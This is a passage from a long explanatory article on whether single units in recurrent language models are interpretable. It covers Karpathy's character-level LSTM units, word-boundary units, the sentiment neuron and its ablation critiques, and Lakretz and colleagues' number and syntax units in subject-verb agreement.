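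Several forget gates sat in that corner. When $f = 1$, the LSTM update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, so the cell state is a running total of everything written to it. This is why Karpathy and colleagues describe these units as nearly perfect integrators. The description is generous, because a cell whose forget gate is only just above 0.9 loses its contents quickly. A unit in the corner can also reset occasionally. A gate that closes once per 70-character line is open for 98.6 per cent of the text, so a line-length unit could appear there. The paper doesn't identify the readable units on the plots.

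No forget gate was shut most of the time, so no unit worked purely from the current input. Gates in the first layer spent much of their time at intermediate values, while those in the upper layers were often nearly open or nearly shut. This difference appeared in all the models, and Karpathy and colleagues write that they struggled to explain it.

In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gate was rarely below 0.1 and the reset gate almost never above 0.9. The researchers take this as a sign that the layer barely used its previous state. The plots rule out long memory in this layer, but it could still have kept information for a few characters. In the version of the GRU they used, an update gate of 0.15 keeps 85 per cent of the old state at each step, so about half remains after four characters.

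### Did the predictions show the same memory?

A readable trace is more convincing if the network also predicts well where the memory would help. To check this, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which estimate the next character from counts of the exact strings that preceded it in the training text. The largest n-gram model, which they call a 20-gram model, used the previous 20 characters. Its test loss was 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.889 on the Linux code, compared with 1.077 and 0.829 for the best recurrent networks. The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes, while the largest recurrent networks took up 11 megabytes.

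These totals are weak evidence of long memory, as Karpathy and colleagues acknowledge. The smoothing method in their n-gram models was designed for words and may suit characters less well. On *War and Peace*, increasing the context from 7 to 20 characters did not improve the n-gram model, because long strings seldom recur exactly. A recurrent network can treat similar strings alike, so it could outperform the n-gram model just by making better use of the last 20 characters.

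Comparing the models character by character is more informative. On *War and Peace*, the LSTM had a clear advantage in predicting the newline. A model limited to 20 characters of context has little information about where a line of about 70 characters will end. On the Linux code, the LSTM's largest advantages were on brackets, whitespace and other characters that give a C program its structure. Units that track line length and indentation would help to predict these characters. This doesn't show that those units were responsible for the advantage, because other units may carry the same information.

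Karpathy and colleagues used closing braces to test the LSTM's memory over different distances. In C, braces enclose blocks of code, and a matching pair can be hundreds of characters apart. The researchers grouped the closing braces in the test set by distance from the opening brace, then compared the average probability that the LSTM and the 20-gram model assigned to the correct character in each group. The LSTM did better at every distance. Its advantage grew up to about 60 characters, then stayed roughly constant up to 400, the longest distance grouped.

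They think the plateau may mean that the LSTM has trouble tracking braces for more than 60 characters, but good memory would also produce a plateau. The 20-gram model can't see any opening brace more than 20 characters back. Beyond that distance, the LSTM's advantage would stay constant if it retained the brace perfectly, and should shrink if it gradually lost it.

Local clues make it hard to decide between these explanations. In tidy code, a closing brace usually starts a new line with less indentation, and both models can use that clue. The test also includes only places where a closing brace occurred, so it doesn't count cases where a model wrongly predicted one. A stricter version would keep the last 20 characters the same and vary only whether a block was still open.

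Hermans and Schrauwen tested memory in generated text instead. They gave each network 2,000 passages of 100 characters that ended in an opening parenthesis and let it continue the text. A trial failed if the network opened a second parenthesis before closing the first, or did not close the first within 500 characters. The five-layer network described above failed in 12 per cent of trials, and a version in which only the top layer fed the output failed in 16 per cent. A one-layer network with about the same number of parameters failed in 28 per cent.

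Hermans and Schrauwen also ran a simple ablation, which Karpathy and colleagues did not. They set one layer's contribution to the output to zero while leaving its connections to the other layers intact. Removing the top layer's contribution increased the loss most, followed by the bottom layer's. Without the bottom layer's contribution, the generated text soon became strings of rare symbols. Without the top layer's, it consisted of word-length strings of plausible syllables, with few real words. Hermans and Schrauwen warn that the contributions are probably not independent, since one layer may offset a strong bias in another. The experiment shows that the top layer mattered for structure longer than a syllable, but not which of the layer's 706 units were responsible.

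### What a larger network fixed

To see what the LSTM still got wrong, Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the correct character received a probability below 0.5. On *War and Peace*, their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42 per cent. They then removed errors in stages, each time asking which ones a particular kind of help could have prevented:

| Kind of error | Share of all errors |
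|---|---|
| An n-gram model with at most nine characters of context got it right | 18% |
| The word, or the part of it read so far, had appeared recently in the text | 6% |
| The word was rare in the training text | 9% |
| The character followed a space, a quotation mark or a newline | 37% |
| Punctuation, and errors with no visible pattern | the remaining 30% |

The shares depend on the order of the stages, because an error that fits two rows counts only in the earlier one. The 18 per cent is also optimistic for the n-gram models, because it includes every error where any one of nine models got the character right.

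When the LSTM failed to predict the letters of a name such as *Mary*, it usually failed in almost the same way when the name appeared again a few words later. Its state could in principle have stored the name, but Karpathy and colleagues found no sign that it did, even though the same network could keep track of being inside a quotation for 230 characters. Tracking quotations, which recur throughout the training text, is much easier than storing an arbitrary string after a single appearance.

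Karpathy and colleagues repeated the analysis with a two-layer LSTM of about 50,000 parameters. It made 184,000 errors, 44,000 more than the network with 26 times as many parameters. An n-gram model could have prevented about 36,000 of the extra errors, or 81 per cent. Another 5,000 had no visible pattern, and the remaining 3,000 fell into the other categories. The larger network had therefore improved mainly at local prediction. They conclude that further progress might require new architectures and not just larger networks.

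These totals are too coarse to show whether the larger network had better long-range units. With a newline every 70 characters, the test set contains only about 4,700 newlines, so even a perfect line-length unit could correct at most 1.4 per cent of all predictions. Karpathy and colleagues don't report whether the small network had a quotation or line-length unit.

However, Karpathy's blog post describes a network trained on the source of a mathematics textbook that sometimes opened a proof and closed it as a lemma, or opened a list and never closed it. These mistakes became less common in larger and better models. He gives no counts, but a breakdown of errors on *War and Peace* would miss long-range errors of this kind.

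### How many units were readable?

The paper gives no figure for the share of readable units. It doesn't explain how its authors searched for them or how many they examined, and they ablated none. The blog post says that "about 5%" of the units had learned something interpretable, which would be 35 in a network of 700. Karpathy doesn't describe how he counted or what a unit had to do to qualify, so the figure is best treated as an informal impression. He also calls his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is largely a distributed representation.

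A later study found a higher share using a different standard. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. They ran the training text through the network again and collected the five contexts in which each unit's absolute value was highest. About 40 units, or 16 per cent, had a pattern that looked meaningful to them. This test is lenient because it ignores each unit's more moderate values and uses text the network had already seen in training. The difference between 5 and 16 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the two networks differ.

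### Units that mark the ends of words

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez describe three of their 40 units. One responds to closing punctuation, and another to strings such as *introdu* and *accommoda*, which are likely to continue with *-ction* or *-tion*. The third, which they call the word unit, peaks at the ends of words. It also peaks inside longer words where a shorter word could have ended, as at *it* in *its* and *according* in *accordingly*.

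Kementchedjhieva and Lopez conclude that the word unit marks the end of a familiar string. They doubt that it simply predicts the next space. It did not peak at a closing bracket, which a space often follows, and its correlation with the model's probability of a space was only 0.08 across the training text.

The low correlation also raises a question about their own interpretation. Most words are followed by a space, and a competent model will often predict one at the end of a word, so a unit that reliably marked word endings should correlate somewhat with the probability of a space. A correlation of 0.08 suggests that this unit also peaks in many other places or misses many endings. They don't report its correlation with the actual ends of words, which would show how reliably it marks them.

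Evidence from the whole hidden state is more systematic. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a second LSTM on its hidden states to mark the boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of a word. They measured its performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of marked boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The second LSTM scored 68.9 on boundaries where a word could also end, as in *drink+ing*, but only 27.6 on boundaries where a word could not end, as in *dis+like*. This suggests that the language model had learned about the parts of words mainly from the ends of whole words.

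They considered themselves lucky to have found such a readable unit and warned that other networks might not have one. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) tested whether other networks had such a unit. They deleted all the spaces from Wikipedia text in English, German and Italian before training, so no unit could develop merely to predict spaces. For each language, they trained an LSTM with 1,024 units per layer and a plain RNN with 2,048.

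To find candidates, Hahn and Baroni sampled 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the end of a word, and calculated each unit's correlation with word endings. Only a few units in each network had a high correlation. The best in the LSTMs reached 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian, and the best in the plain RNNs reached between 0.40 and 0.46. Any count of readable units depends on the threshold used. Hahn and Baroni missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they required a correlation of at least 0.70, and they looked again after a reviewer encouraged them to.

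They then tested the best unit on held-out text with a classifier that had a single adjustable number, the activation above which it reported the end of a word. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the full hidden layer. The F1 scores on ordinary running text were:

| What the classifier read | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one unit | 87.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |
| LSTM, full layer | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
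| Plain RNN, one unit | 65.6 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Plain RNN, full layer | 90.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 |

In the LSTMs, a single unit comes within seven points of the full layer. In the plain RNNs, the gap is 15 to 25 points, although in English and Italian their full layers contain nearly as much information about word endings as the LSTMs' do. This is consistent with how the two types of network update, since only the plain RNN mixes all its units directly at every step. But there was only one network of each type per language, so the update may not have caused the difference.

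A harder test used equal numbers of word-final and other positions, so guessing would be right half the time. No word appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy with the single LSTM unit was 77.5 per cent in English, 80.8 in German and 75.5 in Italian. With the full layer, it was 90.0, 79.7 and 82.9 per cent respectively. The single unit did slightly better than the full layer in German, probably because the full classifier had to fit about a thousand weights to only 1,000 examples.

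The mistakes help to show what the unit tracks. Of the 30 multi-word strings that the German classifier most often failed to split, 24 were common combinations of function words, such as *bis zu* ("up to"). It also often split off strings that can be words on their own, such as *haupt* ("main") from compounds like *Hauptstadt* ("capital city") and *sie* ("she") from *sieben* ("seven"). In English, the unit peaked after *But* in the surname *Buttrich*, where a network reading from left to right has no evidence yet that the word will continue. Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit tracks salient boundaries of several kinds, many of which happen to be the ends of words.

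Hahn and Baroni's evidence is stronger than the coloured traces of 2015 because they checked every unit against a stated property, tested the best one on new text and reported its errors. But they did not ablate that unit, so their results don't show whether the network needs it.

### Has anyone repeated the 2015 result?

No recent study appears to have repeated the search for quotation, line-length and indentation units in a character-level LSTM. *Retro Language Models* (Thomas, 2025) describes a new version of Karpathy's program that uses the LSTM built into the PyTorch software library. The companion post, *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, includes imitation Shakespeare generated by the rebuilt network, which confirms that the training method still works as described. The posts planned for the series cover the code, a plain RNN and an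 LSTM written from scratch, but not an examination of the units.

The closest recent results come from other architectures. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines two neurons, one for double and one for single quotation marks, that Gao and colleagues identified in 2025 in a transformer whose weights are mostly zero. One weight in the same mechanism makes a closing mark less likely while a string is still open. Describing that weight by the current token alone failed because the same mark can open or close a string. An LSTM quotation unit has to resolve the same ambiguity from its stored state, whereas a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens.

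*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a family of ten features that track line length in the early layers of a language model. Each is active over a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen further along the line. The unit that Karpathy and colleagues described in 2015 instead represents position with a single value that declines along the line. They show only one such unit, so their LSTM may also have had others that covered particular parts of the line.

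## How much did the sentiment neuron explain?

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable, a less tangible property than quotation marks, line breaks or word endings, which are visible on the page. The unit became known as the sentiment neuron.

They wanted the state of a language model to summarise a text well enough for a simple classifier to judge its sentiment, and hadn't set out to find a readable unit. A well-known earlier method had learned its summaries from books, and they suspected that this was partly why it did poorly on reviews. They therefore trained their model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes (a byte is one character in ordinary English text).

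The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant, the current input also controls how the old hidden state enters the gates, but the cell state works as in an ordinary LSTM. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and used no sentiment labels. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, or 0.78 in the natural-logarithm units used above.

### From 4,096 numbers to one

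To classify a review, Radford and colleagues ran the frozen network over it from a zero state and kept only the cell state after the last byte, $c_T$. They squashed each value with tanh and trained a logistic regression on the result:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j \tanh(c_{T,j})\Big)$$

The classifier was trained with an L1 penalty, the weight penalty used in sparse probes, which leaves few units with nonzero weights. With few labelled examples, this worked better than the more common penalty on squared weights. An L1 penalty is known to help when most inputs are irrelevant, so its advantage suggested that only a few of the 4,096 units mattered. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the same work, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one stood out when the researchers compared their contributions.

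The researchers then discarded every unit except the sentiment neuron, 4,095 in all, and fitted a single threshold to it. This threshold classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for the classifier that used every unit.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is a collection of sentences from film reviews. On the version with only positive and negative labels, a classifier using the full vector reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.2 for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. OpenAI reports that the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that ensemble, which had used 6,920.

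The network learned without labels, but someone needs labels to pick the sentiment unit out of 4,096 and to find out which sign means "positive". The blog post *Sentiment Neuron*, which reruns the released network, therefore overstates the result when it describes the unit as predicting sentiment accurately even with no labelled data.

### Two peaks and six coloured reviews

Radford and colleagues plotted a histogram of the unit's final value over the IMDB reviews. It has two peaks, one mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones, so a single threshold between them misclassifies few reviews. However, every review in this test is labelled either positive or negative, so the plot can't show whether the unit would also separate lukewarm reviews from enthusiastic ones.

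They also coloured six reviews character by character, using green for positive values and red for negative. The colour changes within a review as the writer moves from praise to complaint, and they describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. The value changes greatly at words such as *best* and *horrendous*, and at the ends of sentences. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value falls after *lost* and again at the end of the sentence, although *in the film* expresses no opinion.

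The researchers picked the six reviews at random from 100 they had selected for high contrast. These examples show how the unit behaves when it changes a lot, but not how often that happens. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they cover every review in the test set.

### Clamping the unit

Karpathy and colleagues had shown traces without testing whether the network used the units. Radford and colleagues tested this by holding the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text, and they printed five random samples for each setting. With the unit at +1, the network generated reviews such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it generated complaints about blank packages and broken products. The negative samples were less consistent, and one opens with "Great little item" before turning to a complaint.

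Radford and colleagues suggest that this mixture reflects the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Given that imbalance, the network would probably have written mostly favourable reviews even without clamping, so the positive samples are weak evidence. The negative samples are stronger evidence, because if one in six unclamped reviews were negative, five in a row would occur by chance about once in 7,800 attempts.

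The experiment therefore gives good evidence that changing this unit changes what the network writes, but much less evidence about the size of the effect. Radford and colleagues did not score many samples, publish unclamped samples or clamp other units for comparison. They describe the clamped quantity as the unit's hidden state, $h$. In an LSTM, $h$ always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so a value of exactly −1 is more extreme than any the unit normally takes.

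Generation also amplifies small effects, because the network's output is fed back in as input. Once a slight push has produced the word *waste*, the other units receive that word and can continue the complaint without a further push. It would be cleaner to give the network a fixed text, clamp the unit and record how the probabilities of words like *great* and *terrible* change at the next step.

Clamping also doesn't show that the network normally relies on this unit alone. Clamping other units might have the same effect, and the network might still generate consistent complaints if this one were held at a neutral value.

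### Where the representation stopped working

Radford and colleagues report several limits, all concerning the full vector. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times more labelled data added little more than one percentage point. The final accuracy was 95.22 per cent, compared with 95.64 per cent for a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most frequent strings of up to five words.

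They offer three explanations. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality and location, which matter little in product reviews. A network that reads byte by byte may retain mainly the last few sentences of a long text. And a linear classifier on fixed features will eventually stop improving, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

Results on other tasks were mixed. The vector beat earlier methods on short film reviews (86.9 per cent against 83.1) and product reviews (91.4 against 86.3). It did not beat them at separating subjective from objective sentences, and it was well behind on a test of opinion phrases (88.5 against 93.3). It also did poorly on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, where its scores had a correlation of 0.792 with human judgements, compared with 0.868 for the best method listed. The sentences in that test describe pictures and videos, in language very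 different from that of product reviews.

### What happened when the unit was missing

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. Using the released network, they trained classifiers on all 4,096 units, on all units except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone. Their datasets were SST, IMDB, a set of short film reviews and a set of product reviews. The figures are percentages correct:

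| What the classifier read | SST | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 points without it, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit hinders the classifier there. They tested on a fifth of each dataset, about 1,900 sentences for SST, so the rise amounts to only two more sentences classified correctly. They also removed each of the other units in turn, and the best resulting classifier scored 92.15 per cent on SST. It got only about seven more sentences right than the full classifier, and its score is the highest of about 4,000, so chance could easily explain the improvement.

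The bottom row qualifies the original claim more seriously. Radford and colleagues compared the unit with the full vector on IMDB, where the reviews are long and the gap is small. On the three datasets of single sentences, the gap is about three points, and using the unit alone produces 24 to 39 per cent more errors.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each set, again using SST. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 24 of the sets would have included the sentiment neuron by chance, so the result must come almost entirely from other units. They also found individual units that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

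The comparison with random sets is uneven, because 100 units give the classifier 100 weights to adjust instead of one. The classifier can also work even if none of the 100 is readable on its own. Suppose the true sentiment is +1 or −1, and each unit's activation is this value plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 7. A threshold on one unit is right 55.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging 100 units reduces the noise to 0.7 and raises the accuracy to 92.3 per cent. Real units share much of their noise, so they would gain less from averaging, but the example shows how 100 units with apparently useless traces can together outperform one whose trace looks perfect.

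### Sufficient but not necessary

A unit is *sufficient* for a label if a classifier given only that unit does about as well as one given the whole vector. It is *necessary* if a classifier given all the other units does much worse. Neither property implies the other. If two units hold identical copies of the sentiment, each is sufficient but not necessary. If the label depends on comparing two units, both may be necessary, though neither is sufficient alone.

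By these definitions, the measurements in the two papers agree. The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient on IMDB, less so on short texts, and not necessary on any of the four datasets. The disagreement is about how to interpret the original measurements. Radford and colleagues concluded from the gap of 0.58 points that almost all the sentiment information in the network was "represented in the very compact form of a single scalar". But the small gap shows only that the other units add little *once the classifier has the sentiment neuron*. Those units can still contain the same information, and Donnelly and Roegiest found that they contain enough to replace the neuron. The original conclusion is therefore wrong if it means that the information exists nowhere else.

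However, Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether a classifier depends on the unit, not whether the network does. The network processed each review with the sentiment neuron intact, and they removed the neuron's value only afterwards, from the classifier's input. During processing, the neuron's output had fed into the gates and candidates of all the other units at every step. Some of the sentiment information in those units may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron.

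Ablating the unit while the network runs would settle this. An experimenter could hold the unit at its average value while the network reads reviews, then train a new classifier on the remaining units. If accuracy collapsed, the other units would have depended on this one for their information. The experimenter could also measure how much the loss rises on words that express an opinion, to see whether the unit matters for prediction. Neither paper reports such a test, although researchers have run similar ablations on units that carry information about grammar.

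### One word at the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how much the final cell state depends on the last thing the network read. They added *Wonderful* or *Terrible* to the end of each test text, left its label unchanged and measured the accuracy of the classifier that reads all 4,096 units:

| Text added | SST | Short film reviews | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
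| *Wonderful*, once | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 91.16 |
| *Terrible*, once | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 90.69 |
| *Wonderful*, ten times | not tested | not tested | not tested | 50.30 |
| *Terrible*, ten times | not tested | not tested | not tested | 53.17 |

One word is enough to make the classifier fail on short texts, but it takes roughly ten on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long.

Averaging the cell state over the whole text, instead of taking its last value, makes the classifier much more robust to added words. Its accuracy on SST was 88.03 per cent with no added word and about 89 per cent with either word added. But averaging lowers accuracy on unaltered short texts by two to five points.

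The test is slightly unfair, since a one-line review that ends in *Wonderful* has arguably become more favourable, so the original label may no longer be right. It also uses the full vector, so it doesn't directly show how much the sentiment neuron changes. Even so, the result fits the coloured reviews, where the unit's value changes with the opinion in the current passage. The training task also gives reason to expect this, because the sentiment of the current sentence helps the network predict the next byte, and training doesn't require it to classify the whole review.

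### Does the unit appear in other networks?

OpenAI expected the phenomenon to be general among large networks trained to predict what comes next. There is good evidence that it recurs in networks trained on Amazon reviews. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), a later version of the original paper, adds a second network, trained with the same settings except for the way its weights were expressed. Its best unit scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB, almost the same as the first network's. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy and found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign. They note that a reproduction by the chip maker Nvidia had the same reversal, which is unsurprising because the sign of a unit is arbitrary.

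In his bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) varied the amount of training data. No sentiment unit appeared with 200,000 reviews. Results improved with 2 million and again with 20 million. Networks with 4,096 units did better than smaller ones. Denk's best classifier on the full vector reached about 87 per cent on SST, compared with the original 92.

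Denk also looked for a spam unit in a network trained on emails and a mood unit in one trained on song lyrics. The spam results were mixed, and no mood unit emerged. But these networks were trained on only 23,220 emails and 57,650 lyrics, far fewer texts than the 200,000 reviews that had failed to produce a sentiment unit. These results are therefore little evidence about whether a network with enough data would develop a spam or mood unit. In *concept neurons*, another Freiburg project, Carvalho reports replicating the sentiment neuron and finds that one unit is enough to identify some parts of speech, while others take several.

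### Why would one unit track sentiment?

Radford and colleagues call this an open question and offer two ideas. One is that sentiment helps prediction, since *This is the* is more likely to be followed by *best* in a favourable review and by *worst* in an unfavourable one.

Results from Nvidia fit this idea. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained networks of the same size on the same reviews with different learning rates and batch sizes. After one pass through the data, a classifier built on a network with a loss of 1.117 bits per character scored 90.2 per cent on SST. At 1.218 bits the score was 87.1, and at 1.380 it was 75.2. Among the better networks the relationship disappears, with 89.0 per cent at 1.110 bits and 89.7 at 1.133. Puri and colleagues tested the full vector, so their figures measure how much information about sentiment the full vector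 holds, not whether a single unit holds it. A badly trained network may also be worse at everything, whether or not sentiment helps it to predict.

The other idea is that an LSTM may tend to keep a fact in one unit because its gates act on each unit separately. To preserve a value stored in one unit, training has to keep one forget gate near 1, whereas a value spread over a hundred units depends on a hundred gates. Hahn and Baroni's comparison of LSTMs with plain RNNs on word boundaries is consistent with this idea. Nobody appears to have compared an LSTM with an ungated network of similar quality on sentiment.

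Later work on transformers suggests that sentiment can be described more generally as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates that need not line up with any single one. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment information across a range of models, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Intervening on this direction affected the models' behaviour, both in toy tasks and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

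The 2017 LSTM may also have had such a direction, with an unusually large share of it in one coordinate, the sentiment neuron. That would explain why a threshold on the unit works so well, and why deleting the unit from the classifier's input does so little harm, since the rest of the direction remains. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), which studied networks trained directly on sentiment labels, warns that focusing on single interpretable units can mislead. This explanation would also support that warning. Researchers could test it on the released network by removing the whole direction at every step and comparing the effect with that of removing only the sentiment neuron.

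## Do single units carry grammar, and does the network depend on them?

To test whether a network depends on single units for grammar, researchers have removed such units while the network was running and measured which abilities it lost. This experiment has not been done for the sentiment neuron. The best-studied case is subject-verb agreement. In *The boys near the car greet the guy*, the verb is plural to agree with *boys*, although the noun just before it, *car*, is singular. A network that matched the verb to that noun would choose *greets*.

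*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied an LSTM that another group had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The network had two layers of 650 units and no special training in agreement. Lakretz and colleagues wrote sentence templates of increasing difficulty and filled them from small pools of words, which gave 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the network as correct when it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

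### Removing 1,300 units, one at a time

They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 did serious damage only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular. These are the main losses, in per cent correct:

| What the network read before the verb | Unit removed | Before | After | Points lost |
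|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the boys near the car* | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| *the boy near the cars* | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 | 33.0 |
| *the boys near the car kindly* | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 | 35.5 |
| *the boy near the cars kindly* | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 | 37.2 |
| *the boys near Pat* | 776 | 68.9 | 39.9 | 29.0 |
| *the boys near the cars* | 776 | 99.0 | 78.3 | 20.7 |
| Sentences from real text | 776 | 93.9 | 75.3 | 18.6 |

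When the verb followed the subject directly, or after one or two adverbs, removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten points. The damage is therefore specific to agreement over a distance. Removing the singular unit also lowered accuracy by less than ten points on the sentences from real text, which mix many constructions, so its role would have been easy to miss without the purpose-built sentences.

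The size of the losses depends partly on the choice to set the unit to zero. Lakretz and colleagues describe the plural unit as storing a value only when the subject is plural, so it would also be near zero after a singular subject. Setting it to zero may therefore both remove the signal for "plural" and supply the signal for "singular". Holding the unit at its average over both kinds of sentence would be a gentler test. The network clearly uses the unit, but some of the 44 points may come from the misleading value.

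### Following the singular unit through a sentence

In *The boy near the cars greets the guy*, the singular unit's gates keep the number of *boy* stored until the network predicts the verb. At *boy*, the forget gate closes, which clears the old content, and the input gate opens, which writes a negative value for "singular". During *near the cars*, the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the plural noun *cars* can't overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens at *cars*, the last word before the verb, because the network predicts the verb from its state at that point. The unit's output weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by the unit's negative value raises the score of *greets*. After the verb, the unit can store new content.

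Averaged over all sentences of this type, the recorded gates follow this scheme closely, except that the input gate stays partly open on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as *car doors*, where the second noun determines the number. This late closing might also explain why the cell state falls below −1 before the verb. A single write into an empty cell cannot take it that low, because the input gate and the candidate are both smaller than 1 in magnitude. The unit must have added to its content at another word or kept some from before the subject.

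Since the network still handled easy sentences without these two units, the information had to exist elsewhere as well. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the subject's number from all the *other* units at the moment the network read the subject. They then applied the same probe to later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is reliably wrong. The score stayed fairly high up to the second *the* and fell to 0 at the second noun. The other units still encoded number in the same way, but they now encoded the number of *cars*. A new probe trained at *cars* would have hidden this switch. The second noun in these sentences always has the opposite number to the subject, so the new probe could have inferred the subject's number from the number of *cars*.

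They identified ten of these short-range units. Removing all ten together damaged agreement in easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten. They also report, only as an impression, that the two long-range units nearly always held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, perhaps because the short-range units pushed the prediction towards the wrong number.

### A unit that follows the sentence structure

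The gates of the number units have to open and close at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that units tracking syntax control these gates, and searched for them using a label unrelated to grammatical number, the count of grammatical constituents still open at each word. In *Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, this count climbs to 6 at *teachers* and drops to 2 at *are*. The count normally rises with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 positions in a way that separated the two.

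A linear regression on the hidden state explained 85 per cent of the variance in the count. A small group of units had exceptionally large weights in the regression. Removing this group generally damaged agreement across a distracting noun more than removing random groups of the same size, although the result for *the boys near the car* was borderline (p = 0.052).

Within this group, only unit 1150 had an easily readable trace. Its value rises from the subject to the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a clause with its own noun and verb separates the subject from the main verb. It also has unusually strong connections to both number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming weights, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 below. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units to keep their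 content and block new input. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes them to update.

These weights are good evidence of how unit 1150 can affect the gates, but they don't show how much the gates depend on it. In the one-at-a-time ablation, removing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, but removing the number units did, so other units probably help control the gates. Lakretz and colleagues do not report a direct test, such as clamping unit 1150 at a negative value in the middle of a sentence and checking whether the singular unit loses its content.

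They conclude that the network relies to some extent on real syntactic structure. Other researchers had suggested that LSTMs might succeed with shortcuts, such as copying the number of the first noun. The ablations alone can't rule out this shortcut, because the subject is the first noun in every template in the table. The behaviour of unit 1150 counts against it, and a follow-up in Italian provides better evidence.

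### Twenty Italian networks and two agreements at once

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, used an existing Italian LSTM and trained 19 more, differing only in their random starting weights. In each network they ranked the units by how much damage removing each one did, then removed the top ones together. With a plural subject and a singular distractor, average accuracy reached chance after two removals, and every network reached chance before the fourth. After further removals, average accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, meaning the networks almost always chose the singular verb.

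In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit stored the subject's grammatical number when the network read the subject and held it until the verb. In seven of these networks, a single unit tracked both singular and plural, with opposite signs. Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender, and removing three units reduced accuracy on gender agreement to near chance. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had worried that they found their readable word unit in one network by luck, but luck is no longer a plausible explanation for number units in LSTMs of this design.

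The Italian networks also handled sentences such as *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows*. In the network whose traces Lakretz and colleagues show, the number unit returned to about zero after *says* and then stored the number of *friend*, which a rule that copied the first noun's number could not do.

Storing only one grammatical number at a time should cause errors when two agreements are open at once. In *The sons that the girl near the fathers loves avoid the farmer*, the number unit stores "plural" at *sons* and has to hold it until *avoid*. The network also needs the number of *girl* for *loves*, but the short-range units can't carry it past *fathers*. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that agreement would fail on the inner verb but not on the outer verb, even though the outer verb is further from its subject.

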